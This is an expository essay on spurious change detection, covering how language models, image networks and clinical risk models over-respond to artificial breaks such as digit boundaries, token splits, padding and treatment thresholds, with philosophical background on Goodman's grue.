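# Spurious change detection: when learned features, rewards and monitors react to artificial discontinuities

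## What makes a detected change spurious

A detected change is spurious when a learned system responds strongly even though the quantity it should track has changed little or not at all. The usual cause is a discontinuity in something between the system and that quantity, such as the notation, a measuring instrument, a time limit in training, or a threshold in a scoring formula. The problem occurs in language models, in systems that learn from rewards, and in the software that monitors both.

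The steps from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 are the same size, but the numeral gains a digit at 10, so a system that reads written digits may respond more strongly there. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared the internal states of six language models for neighbouring numbers. The change in internal state from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average for the other steps, while the ratio was near 1 at 15, where the number of digits stays the same.

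A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer. The list at one layer for one input position is called an activation. A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a text, that the network represents in its activations. Usage varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions in the space of activations, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. It helps to distinguish these components from the property they represent, because a component can switch on or off while the property stays the same.

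A common tool for finding such pieces is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reproduce one layer's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time (*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, 2026). Each unit, or latent, has its own direction, so the SAE represents an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that the dictionary entries are "monosemantic", with one meaning each (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

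A reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a system's behavior, and training adjusts the system to increase that number. When nobody can write a formula for good output, developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to score outputs, and use its score as the reward. A monitor is a procedure that tracks a model or its data and raises an alarm when its measurements suggest a change.

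### A working definition

Let x be the reference variable, meaning the quantity in the world or in the task whose changes the system should track. Let D(a, b) be the size of the system's response when the input goes from a to b. For a feature, D might be the distance between two activations; for a reward model, the difference between two scores; for a monitor, the rise in its alarm statistic. Take a step that moves x by some amount δ, and compare the response with the usual response to moves of the same size:

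R(a, b) = D(a, b) ÷ (average D over other steps that also move x by δ)

A change is spurious when x moved little but D is much larger than it is for equal moves of x elsewhere, so R is well above 1. A large D alone doesn't show that a change is spurious, because a sensitive system has a large D everywhere. In a sluggish system, even a small D can be five times too big for the step. R is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a threshold above 1, which should depend on how much D varies among ordinary steps.

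Whether two moves are equal depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 10 measures 0.105 and the step from 10 to 11 measures 0.095, so a system that codes numbers by their ratios ought to respond about a tenth more strongly to the first. Cacioli cites earlier evidence that language models compress magnitude in roughly this way. But this doesn't explain the six models' results, because over the experiment's range of 4 to 20, a purely logarithmic code would give an R of about 1.05 for the step from 9 to 10, far below the lowest ratio Cacioli measured. For other quantities, the choice of scale could determine whether a detected change counts as spurious. A pay rise from 10,000 to 20,000 is the same size as one from 100,000 to 110,000 if x is money, but ten times as large if x is proportional change in money.

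The comparison is more convincing if the investigator runs the same test at the suspected boundary and at a placebo boundary, a position where no break exists. This check is modeled on the placebo cutoffs in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023).

Three different situations fit the definition. In the first, x does not change, as when 100 degrees Celsius is rewritten as 212 degrees Fahrenheit, or "7" as "seven". Since δ is then zero, the right comparison is how much D varies between other pairs of inputs with the same x. If the system barely reacts to most rewritings but reacts strongly to one of them, that strong reaction is spurious.

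A detected change can also be spurious when x changes slightly but the response is disproportionately large, as between 9 and 10. This is harder to fix than a response when x hasn't changed, because some response is correct. If a developer trained the system to ignore the boundary entirely, it would be unable to tell 9 from 10.

In the remaining case, something in the world has changed, but not x. Suppose x is the traffic on a road, and a camera's count of cars drops every evening because the light fades, even though the traffic stays the same. As a measure of x, this drop is as spurious as a response to a change of notation. But it carries true information about the light, which someone deciding when to turn on the street lamps might want. Training the response away would lose that information, whereas training away a response to the difference between "7" and "seven" loses nothing comparable.

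All of this assumes that an investigator can tell a break in x from a break in the notation or the apparatus. That is usually easy, though less so than it looks, and "artificial" cannot simply mean man-made. Where the voting age is 18, a model that predicts whether someone may vote should jump on the person's eighteenth birthday, even though they are only one day older than the day before. A model that predicts reaction times should not jump on that day, although the line at 18 is just as man-made in its case.

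### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a sharp version of this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He asked why evidence supports some generalisations but not others that fit it equally well. Given a date t, a thing is grue if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Bleen is the same with the colours swapped. If t is still in the future and every emerald examined so far is green, then every one of those emeralds is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for any emerald first observed after t.

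Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words are taken as basic. Most people first object that grue is contrived because its definition mentions a date. But speakers who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words would define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions one. Each vocabulary defines the other in the same way, so the form of the definitions doesn't show which is natural.

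This is a problem for anyone who wants to detect changes. If miners keep digging up green emeralds after t, an English speaker reports no change, but a grue speaker reports that the colour of newly found emeralds changed at t from grue to bleen.

Gemes (1987), in *The World in Itself*, concluded that there is no absolute fact about when a thing changes colour, just as there is none about when it moves. Change is relative to a frame of reference, which the predicates of a language usually supply. A green speaker can call a switch from grue to bleen merely nominal because the thing stays green, but a grue speaker can say the same of a switch from green to blue, since the thing stays grue. Examining microstructure doesn't settle the matter. If green things have microstructure X and blue things have Y, we can define a structure that is present when a thing has X before the year 2000 or Y from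 then on. An emerald that stays green loses that structure in 2000, so under this description its microstructure changes.

Goodman's definition doesn't require any emerald to change colour, though many retellings have grue emeralds turning from green to blue at t. The date concerns when somebody observes the stone, and a believer in grue expects only that the emeralds still in the ground at t are blue and have been all along. Goodman later objected to the misreading in print. The confusion is understandable, because there is also a time-indexed version, which Gemes uses, in which a thing is grue *at a time* if it is green and the time is before t, or blue and the time is t or later. Under that version, a stone would have to turn from green to blue at t to remain grue, while a stone that keeps its colour changes its label. With t set at the start of 2000, the two versions classify three stones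 as follows.

| Stone | Date of observation counts (Goodman's original) | Current date counts (time-indexed) |
|---|---|---|
| Green throughout, first observed in 1990 | grue, permanently | grue until 2000, bleen afterwards |
| Green throughout, first observed in 2005 | bleen, permanently | grue until 2000, bleen afterwards |
| Blue throughout, first observed in 2005 | grue, permanently | bleen until 2000, grue afterwards |

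In practice, the time-indexed version resembles a single object under continuous observation, where an alarm goes off on a certain day. Goodman's original version is closer to a data set that arrives in batches, where no record changes but later records carry a different label from earlier ones. A network can learn this kind of rule that depends on the date from its training data.

### Replies to the symmetry

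One reply starts from how we check whether a stone is green or grue. Looking at the stone is enough to tell whether it is green, but Scorzato (2025) writes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that checking whether it is grue takes "a colorimeter and a clock". Under Goodman's original definition, even the clock is not enough once t is well past, because sorting a drawer of unlabelled green emeralds into grue and bleen requires a record of when each was first examined.

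Scorzato makes the point exact by postulating that the margin of error of a single direct measurement is always convex, which means that if two values lie within the margin, so does everything between them. A thermometer can give 20 degrees plus or minus 1, but not "either 20 plus or minus 1, or 30 plus or minus 1", although a calculation from several readings might. Suppose we examine a newly found emerald at roughly t, with a colorimeter accurate to a few nanometres and a clock accurate to a minute. In terms of colour and time, the uncertainty forms one box. In terms of grue and bleen, it splits into two separate boxes, because the stone is grue if the true time was just before t and bleen if it was just after.

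According to Scorzato, the grue speaker has three options, each with a drawback. A larger box around both pieces admits possibilities that the instruments had excluded. A smaller box around one piece implies more precision than the instruments have. The third option is to suppose a new physical quantity that a grue-meter could measure directly, but then the grue theory needs more basic quantities than the green theory.

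How much this proves depends on whether the list of direct measurements is fixed. Gemes had already imagined a person whose physiology changes at t, so that blue things afterwards look the way green things looked before. Such a person could learn "grue" by having examples pointed out, but could not learn "green" that way. Scorzato's answer is that we can choose which concepts to treat as logically basic, but not what we can measure. That seems right for human beings, but it is less reassuring for learned systems, because what they measure directly is an engineering decision and need not match what their designers find obvious. A network whose input includes a timestamp receives the time directly, and a network that takes in numbers as strings of digits receives the length of the string at least as directly as the quantity.

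Another reply, that green is simpler than grue, has the problem that simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. Scorzato shows how to make any theory look simple by gathering all its hypotheses into one new symbol Ξ, so that the theory consists of the single law Ξ = 0. Vocabulary matters little for long theories, because a grue speaker can define green and blue once, in a fixed number of words, and every later sentence will be as short as its English counterpart. But the claim about emeralds is only one sentence long, so those definitions account for the whole difference in length.

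Scorzato's remedy is to compare only formulations that leave the same quantities measurable to the same precision, and to choose the shortest. This generally excludes Ξ, since no one can measure it with a convex margin of error. Scorzato concedes that requiring convexity alone would not be enough. It would reject good theories because they contain things nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and it would accept a simplistic rule with a long list of exceptions.

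Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, regards the riddle as a confusion about causes. We expect the next emerald to be green because we expect whatever makes emeralds green to go on doing so, and we know of no cause that would change their colour on a given date. Briggs illustrates this by replacing blue with *fast*, so that a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 21 October 1978, or fast and observed after that date. The logic is the same, but nobody is inclined to predict fast emeralds. Autumn leaves, by contrast, do turn from green to red around a certain date. We know why they do, and a grue-type predicate with the right date predicts their colour well.

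This probably only moves Goodman's problem to causes, since our knowledge of causes also comes from past cases, and a grue speaker could describe causes in grue-like terms, much as Gemes did with microstructure. It is still the most useful of the replies as a working rule, because it asks us to check whether anything happens to x at a boundary rather than whether the boundary looks artificial. A leaf itself changes in autumn, whereas going from 9 to 10 gives the numeral an extra digit but only increases the quantity by one unit.

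### Artifacts in deep networks

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies the grue problem to the features that deep networks learn. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. In the best-known one, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence, after the photograph was overlaid with a pattern of pixels too faint for people to see. If x is the animal in the picture, the detected change is clearly spurious, because x stayed the same.

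Buckner's argument rests on 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which count against the explanation that the network had learned noise from its training images. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new images well. Networks trained on data with the fragile features removed were harder to fool but less accurate. So the features carry real predictive information, though people can't perceive them. On one traditional view that Buckner discusses, humans favour green over grue because evolution tuned our senses to properties that were useful to our ancestors. A network has no such evolutionary history. Its preferred features might be real properties of the world that we miss, or by-products of the network.

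To account for by-products, Buckner adds a third category, the artifact, to signal and noise. An artifact can be useful for prediction without being a property of the thing under study. Lens flare in a photograph gives good information about where the light source is, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner also describes a stretch of forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. During that period the migraine predicted the forest perfectly, even though it was not a property of the forest.

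The example closest to this subject is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a function by adding up sine waves, and where the function jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9 percent of the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of them removes it. The overshoot is a good guide to the jump's location but not to the function's value beside it. The break in x is real here, but the processing exaggerates it, so detecting a real break in the right place does not show that the size of the response is right.

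Whether the overshoot is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. Someone looking for edges may find it useful. Buckner makes the same point with J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film, in which one fan counted 721 lens flares. Abrams wanted them there, so for the audience they are part of the picture. A feature that people find unintelligible is not necessarily an artifact either. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks uniformly dark to us may show strong contrasts to another bird.

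Buckner proposes several ways to investigate. One is to trace a feature's origin. Researchers traced the checkerboard defects in early computer-generated images to the step length of one operation in the network, and could then remove them. Another is triangulation, which means looking for the feature with different methods, because an artifact of one method should not appear in the others. A third is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. If manipulating a pattern in a protein chain changed how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real, whereas curing the migraine does nothing to the forest. Buckner admits that intervention may be too strict a requirement for some sciences, and that researchers need some idea of a feature's origin before they can triangulate, because otherwise they don't know what to vary.

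Cacioli's results with numerals show why that last caveat matters. All six models, from five families, respond too strongly at 10. Their agreement isn't good evidence that quantity itself changes at 10, because the decimal numerals cause the excess response and all six models take them in, so the comparison never varies the cause.

Even Gemes, who denies that the world comes already divided into categories, leaves a standard for judging them. Someone who thinks in "pawberries", which are strawberries before 2000 and nightshade berries afterwards, and who has learned that pawberries are nutritious, will eat nightshade after 2000 and soon die. For Gemes this shows only that "strawberry" is the better category for creatures with our digestion and interests. That is enough for a verdict of "spurious", provided that whoever gives the verdict states the reference variable, x. If a program adds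 up prices, x is the quantity and the extra response at 10 is spurious, but if it sets figures in columns, x is the width of the numeral, which jumps at 10, so a smooth response would be wrong. The choice of x depends on the purpose. Once someone has chosen x and the scale for it, they can measure whether D jumps where x does not, and a grue speaker with the same instruments would get the same answer.

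## Breaks in the input format that reach the hidden states

People also respond unevenly to evenly spaced changes, and psychologists call one form of this categorical perception. In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues synthesised syllables that ran from "ba" to "da" in equal acoustic steps. American listeners found it easier to tell a "ba" from a "da" than two "ba"s apart, even when the acoustic difference was the same. Later experimenters found the effect with colours, musical intervals and morphed faces, and in other species. One explanation is that after enough practice at sorting sounds into two groups, a listener learns to hear a wider gap between them. The other is that the stimulus arrives in a format that already has a break in it, and the break carries through to perception. The two are hard to separate in people, since anyone who has learned colour words also has eyes with only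 a few types of colour receptor.

### How learning a category stretches the space around its boundary

Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, modelled the first explanation. As their network learned two categories, its hidden activations for different categories moved apart and those for the same category moved together. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, give a reason to expect this of any noisy classifier. Deep inside a category, it does no harm if noise makes two neighbouring inputs look alike, because both get the same label. Near the boundary, the same confusion produces a wrong label. They show that a network which encodes its inputs efficiently for classification should minimise

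coding cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) ÷ F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here p(x) is how often the input x occurs, F_cat(x) measures how quickly the category probabilities change as x moves, and F_code(x), the network's sensitivity, measures how quickly its activity changes relative to its noise. F_cat is large near a category boundary, so extra sensitivity lowers the loss most there. Suppose two inputs are equally common, one at the boundary with F_cat = 9 and one inside a category with F_cat = 1, and the network has 4 units of sensitivity to share between them. An even split gives 9/2 + 1/2 = 5, while three units at the boundary and one inside give 9/3 + 1/1 = 4. A small step δ in x changes the pattern of activity by an amount proportional to δ² × F_code(x), so more sensitivity at the boundary means a longer distance between the activity patterns of nearby inputs there.

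The experiments agree with the theory. In one, a network with two hidden layers processed images that morphed smoothly from a handwritten 4 into a 9. Before training, the distances between neighbouring images in the hidden layers were roughly even. After training, they peaked where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9, more clearly in the deeper layer. In a larger network that sorted cats from dogs, the early layers responded most where a tongue appeared in the morph. The last hidden layer did not react to the tongue and separated only images on opposite sides of the cat/dog boundary.

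This stretching is not spurious when the reference variable is the category, because the network was trained to separate the categories. It becomes spurious if someone uses the same distances to measure how much two pictures differ.

### Six language models and the numbers around 10

Cacioli tested the second explanation, that a break in the format is enough. A program called a tokenizer splits the text a language model reads into tokens, such as words, parts of words or digits. For most tokenizers, a number gains a token when it gains a digit. The six models had between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B both before and after its developers tuned it to follow instructions.

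Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20, and thirteen numbers from 70 to 130, into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". For each number, Cacioli averaged the hidden states over four sentences, then measured the distance between every pair of averages and compared the results with two formulas:

smooth: d(a, b) = |ln a − ln b|

with a boundary: d(a, b) = |ln a − ln b| + λ × B(a, b)

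B is 1 if the two numbers differ in digit count and 0 otherwise, and λ was fixed at 1. The measure of fit was a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances, not their sizes. At both 10 and 100, the boundary formula fitted better in all six models at every middle layer in the main test. The table gives the average increase in correlation from the boundary term. A negative number means that the smooth formula fitted better.

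| Model | Extra token at 10? | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Placebo at 150 | Hot/cold | Invented words, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | no | +0.023 | +0.319 | +0.017 | −0.062 | +0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | no | +0.032 | +0.305 | +0.016 | −0.069 | +0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | yes | +0.060 | +0.268 | +0.042 | −0.038 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | +0.063 | +0.279 | +0.016 | −0.027 | +0.004 |
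| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | +0.035 | +0.162 | +0.012 | −0.009 | +0.017 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | yes | +0.087 | +0.476 | +0.012 | −0.039 | +0.007 |

At a second placebo boundary, 15, the smooth formula fitted better in all six models. For the hot/cold column, Cacioli used temperatures from −20 to 100 °C and placed the boundary at about 22 °C, where English speakers might switch from "cold" to "hot". The invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", stood in for the numbers 4 to 20. The boundary term improved the fit slightly when the prompt first listed these words in order, but added almost nothing or made the fit worse when the prompt gave no order.

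The correlations show that a boundary effect exists but give little information about its size. With λ at 1, the formula places every pair that crosses the boundary farther apart than every pair that doesn't, so it predicts a longer distance from 9 to 10 than from 4 to 9. Any λ above about 0.7 would give the same ranking.

Two other measurements are better guides to the size of the boundary effect. The ratio R for the step from 9 to 10 was lowest in Phi and highest in Mistral. Cacioli also ran a regression that predicted the distances from log distance, then added the boundary. The boundary explained a further 5 percent of the variance in the tuned Llama and 27 percent in Phi, with the other models in between. Phi has the largest share of variance despite having the lowest R, probably because log distance explains its hidden states poorly and leaves more variance for the boundary to explain.

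*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion study, found that log magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent of the variance in distances between representations of numbers from 1 to 1,000, while digit count explained 8 to 15 percent. So these models represent quantity mostly smoothly, with an extra shift where the numeral gains a digit.

The extra distance also seems to affect the models' answers. When Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, four of the models were right at least 99.9 percent of the time, so their accuracy was too high to show a boundary effect. But those four favoured their answer more strongly when the two numbers were on opposite sides of 10 than when they were equally far apart on the same side. This extra confidence is justified, since a two-digit whole number is always larger than a one-digit one, but a boundary effect would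 do harm in tasks that depend on how far apart two numbers are.

### Llama and the missing token

Llama's tokenizer encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each. Llama still shows the warping between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, so the warping doesn't require an extra token. Cacioli concludes that the extra character is enough, and that the warping is therefore structural, meaning it comes from the format and doesn't require a learned category.

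I think the Llama result points the other way. Llama receives token number 24 for "9" and token number 605 for "10" rather than the characters, and nothing in those labels indicates that one of them stands for a longer string. Llama can only have learned the difference from how people use the two numerals. Many English style guides spell out whole numbers below ten, and the *Chicago Manual of Style* generally spells them out up to one hundred, so the numerals on either side of these thresholds appear in somewhat different kinds of text.

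Testing an untrained network would help to separate the two explanations, because its distances reflect only the format. Cacioli found similar warping in Llama before and after instruction tuning, but did not test a network before any training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did, and found roughly even distances.

Other work supports the narrower claim that models mix how a number is written with how large it is. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with log distance and with edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into the other. Log distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variance, edit distance alone about 21 percent,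 and the two together about 73 percent. Telling the models that the numbers were integers lowered the share explained by edit distance alone to about 16 percent.

Marjieh and colleagues write that they chose this range because each number in it is a single token in all six models. Cacioli's token counts support this for Llama, but the counts for Mistral-7B make it doubtful for Mixtral, which comes from the same developer. Marjieh and colleagues also show how the mixture can cause errors. When asked which of two test tubes has a concentration closer to 331, a model should choose 357 over 231, even though 231 differs from 331 by only one character. The models' bias towards similar strings led to some wrong answers on such questions.

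### Where the warping is and where it matters

To test whether the models use the warped distances, Cacioli used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the tuned Llama's hidden states, to find the direction that best separates numbers below 10 from the rest. Cacioli then used activation patching, pushing the hidden states along that direction one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's confidence changed when it compared two numbers.

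At layer 5, where the warping was still forming, the push changed confidence by 0.621, compared with a usual level of about 8. A push of the same length in a random direction changed it by 0.009. The effect was 0.018 at layer 16 and 0.058 at layer 23, near where the geometry was clearest. Cacioli's companion study found a similar pattern for magnitude in the same model. The layer with the clearest geometry may therefore be a poor place to look for the computation.

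The size of the push complicates this reading. Cacioli scaled it by the length of the probe's weight vector, and a probe needs smaller weights when the two groups are farther apart. The push may therefore have been weakest where the warping was strongest. The effect of random pushes of the same length also fell, from 0.009 at layer 5 to 0.002 at layer 16. The effect of the category push fell about 35-fold over the same layers, so weaker pushes probably explain only part of the decline.

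Testing a single direction also gives limited evidence. Cacioli notes in the companion study that many different directions fit the data perfectly, because there are 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, and that later layers might use magnitude in a way that a push along one direction doesn't disturb. Both patching experiments are better evidence that the early layers matter than that the later layers don't.

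### How good the controls are

The control ranges are narrower than the test ranges. The numbers from 4 to 20 span a factor of 5, while those around the placebo at 15 run only from 11 to 19. A fixed λ of 1 does little to disadvantage the narrower range, because in both ranges it ranks every crossing pair above every other pair. A narrow range is a problem mainly because magnitude varies less, so noise and other features of the numerals have more influence on the ranking.

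A more serious weakness is that the numeral barely changes at the placebo at 15. Every number from 11 to 19 begins with 1, and so does every number from 130 to 170. Going from 9 to 10 changes both the length of the string and every character in it. A placebo at 20 or 200 would separate these two changes, because the first digit changes there but the length doesn't. Without one, the experiment can't distinguish an effect of digit count from a more general effect of edit distance.

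The placebo at 150 is also an imperfect control. Its effects are tiny beside those at 100, but for the tuned Llama and Mistral they are about 70 percent as large as the effects at 10. The invented words raise a similar doubt, because they have an effect even though their format doesn't break at that point. Cacioli describes this effect as 3 to 10 times smaller than that of real numbers, but in the tuned Llama and Qwen it is about half as large.

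The larger effect at 100 is also hard to interpret. Cacioli attributes it to a bigger break, saying that every tokenizer adds a token there. Llama's tokenizer does not, yet the tuned Llama has the largest proportional increase. The numbers also less than double from 70 to 130, so the smooth formula has little variation to explain. Its best correlations in that range were between 0.14 and 0.44, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 for the numbers from 4 to 20, so a boundary term had much more room to improve the fit.

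The temperature test is the weakest of the controls. From −20 to 100 °C, the numeral loses a digit after −10, loses its minus sign at zero, and gains a digit at 10 and another at 100, although Cacioli treats the range as having a verbal category but no break in format. If such breaks stretch distances, they push apart pairs like 5 and 15 that lie on the same side of 22, which counts as evidence against a hot/cold boundary whether or not one exists. The smooth formula uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero and below, so this range must have needed a different scale.

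A placebo boundary at 43 °C, in a range from 35 to 51 °C, avoids these breaks. The smooth formula did better there too, and in four of the six models its lead was larger than at the hot/cold boundary, so the words may still have a weak effect. Cacioli acknowledges that the boundary between "hot" and "cold" is fuzzy and that a sharper category would make a better test.

The main result survives these objections, but its cause could be the number of digits, the number of changed characters or the way people use the numerals. The evidence comes from four sentences and six fairly small models, so it is also unclear how far the exact effect sizes generalise.

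### Other effects of tokens

Newer models may have token breaks elsewhere. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured token counts for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The counts are consistent with a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the start of a number. In that case, the first extra token comes at 1,000. Researchers could then test whether the warping comes from tokens, in which case it should be strongest between 999 and 1,000, or from the length of the written numeral, in which case it should also appear at 10 and 100.

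The way a number is written also affects embedding models, which turn a text into one vector so that software can compare texts. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on physical measurements. In the two models it examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". A linear probe trained to recover the true distances from the vectors raised the average rank correlation only from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that the usual similarity score was not merely failing to extract information the vectors contained.

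A prompt can also end in the middle of a token. Suppose a tokenizer treats "Paris" as one token and a user stops typing after "Par". The model has rarely seen the token for "Par" followed by one for "is", so it gives the obvious completion a low probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are you going to finish that?* that leading models gave the correct continuation a probability about a thousand times lower after such prompts than after prompts that ended at a token boundary.

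Larger models did no better and often did worse. The problem can also occur when the text ends on a complete word, because in Chinese up to a quarter of word boundaries fall inside a token. Xu and colleagues also confirmed that recent inference-time methods can correct the distortion exactly, without retraining the model.

### The first token and the joins between documents

A token's position can affect its activation more than its meaning does. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, a step called attention updates each token's activation with information from that token and the ones before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed nearly every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the first position. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of them produced massive activations, in which a few values are far above the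 normal range. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it. Attention therefore applies the same transformation to it in every prompt, which turns its activation towards a particular direction, and an early layer greatly amplifies activations in that direction. If x is the meaning of the word, this is an extreme case of spurious change, because moving the word from first to second place changes its activation enormously.

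Many models put a special start marker first, which keeps the user's first word out of that position. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the marker to test whether the position or the marker attracts attention. They measured the share of attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) that gave the first position more than 30 percent of their attention. Removing the marker lowered this share from 94 to 89 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, with little change from the third layer onwards, and from 87 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training, in which later tokens could attend only to a limited window of text that often excluded the first position, so the model came to rely on the marker itself.

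Models appear to perform about as well without the spikes. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. The first token still received about as much attention as before. It seems to serve as a harmless default target for attention heads that have nothing to contribute, so this part of the break may be useful to the model.

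Training creates more first tokens because developers fill long sequences by placing unrelated documents end to end. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common set of precautions. Each token can attend only to its own document, the position count restarts at every join, and the model isn't penalised for failing to predict a new document's first token. The model's developers also cut long documents at different random places in each pass through the data.

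*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that blocking attention across joins improved predictions for ordinary collections of documents, but that allowing it helped when the documents were related. When two documents report the same event, for example, the second is partly a real continuation of the first. Peng and colleagues cite evidence that any token prevented from attending to earlier ones will attract attention as a first token does. Blocking therefore removes the previous document's influence but gives each new document its own first-token break.

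### Image borders

Image networks have a similar problem at the edge of the picture. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and at the border part of the filter has no pixels under it. The usual solution is to surround the image with zeros, which is called padding. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. In one scene, a clearly visible light scored only 7 percent, but shifting the image up or down restored a high score.

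To isolate the cause, Alsallakh and colleagues gave the network a blank image. Lines appeared along the borders of its internal maps and spread inwards in deeper layers. The lights that the detector missed were in places where these lines suppressed its response. Padding with mirrored pixels instead of zeros made the scores nearly even across the image.

Borders can mislead researchers as well as detectors. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) studies a model of brain responses in which an apparent group of units reacted strongly to every stimulus. The group disappeared when the researchers sampled only the central parts of the model's internal maps, which showed that padding had produced it. They still kept these units in their main analysis because padding effects are part of how the network normally operates. That is reasonable for describing the network, but treating the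 group as a discovery about vision would be a mistake.

Splitting a large image into tiles puts borders in the middle of the scene. *OlmoEarth v1.3* (2026), which covers a model for satellite images, reports visible differences between neighbouring pixels from different tiles, especially over water, where the surface hardly varies. Overlapping the tiles did not remove these seams. The developers instead let the model process a large area at once, with each pixel using a 16-by-16 window centred on it. This removed the seams, but the model now runs on larger inputs and with a different attention pattern than in training.

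## Cut-offs and instrument changes in the training data

A model can learn a jump that isn't in its input format if people or instruments put one into its training examples. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, on a continuous scale, and a patient at 3.6 mg/dL is barely sicker than one at 3.4. But the intensive care scoring systems APACHE II and SOFA both have a cut-off at 3.5. If doctors treat patients above such a cut-off more aggressively, patients on either side of it will die at different rates, and a model trained on the hospital's records will learn the difference.

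### Round numbers in hospital records

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched four sets of records for jumps of this kind. One covers pneumonia patients in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The others cover three periods of intensive care at a single hospital, with between 24,509 and 76,540 hospital stays each. The researchers used generalised additive models, which predict risk as a sum of separate curves:

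log-odds of death = f₁(age) + f₂(creatinine) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Because the models add the curves together, a doctor can plot any curve to see how the predicted risk changes with one measurement while the others stay fixed. Lengerich and colleagues built the curves from decision trees, which can represent a sudden step that a smoother model would blur. The models predicted deaths about as well as neural networks.

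Trees produce steps everywhere, so the researchers needed a way to pick out the steps that matter. They replaced the curve around each step with a straight line and compared how well the two versions fit the recorded deaths:

T = log P(deaths | curve with the step) − log P(deaths | curve with the line)

A large positive T favours a real jump. Refitting the model on 100 random resamples of the data showed how stable each result was. A second test looked for curves that peak and then fall as a measurement gets worse. The main findings were:

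| Measurement | Records | Pattern in the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | pneumonia | climbs fast from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays flat up to 80 |
| Systolic blood pressure | pneumonia | jumps up when pressure falls below 80 mmHg |
| Creatinine | pneumonia | falls above 5 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | newest intensive care | highest from 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply |
| Sodium | all intensive care | starts to fall at 150 mEq/L, and is lower above 155 than at 145 |
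| Age | all intensive care | early jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out, but the one at 80 remains |

Some diagnoses also appeared to protect patients. In the pneumonia records, after adjustment for the other recorded risks, a history of chest pain was associated with more than 30 percent lower odds of death, asthma with 20 percent lower odds and chronic lung disease with 18 percent lower odds. None of these conditions helps anyone survive pneumonia. The odds were probably lower because doctors treat such patients sooner and more aggressively.

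The link to treatment is easiest to see in a formula. If q(m) is the share of patients with measurement m who receive a treatment, then

observed risk(m) = q(m) × risk with treatment(m) + (1 − q(m)) × risk without it(m)

When doctors follow a line strictly, q jumps from 0 to 1 there, and the observed risk jumps by the difference between the two risks. A downward jump therefore means that the treatment helps patients at the line and would probably help those just short of it. If the two risks are equal at the line, there is no jump. When doctors follow the line loosely, q rises gradually and the jump becomes a hump. Lengerich and colleagues produced both shapes in simulations.

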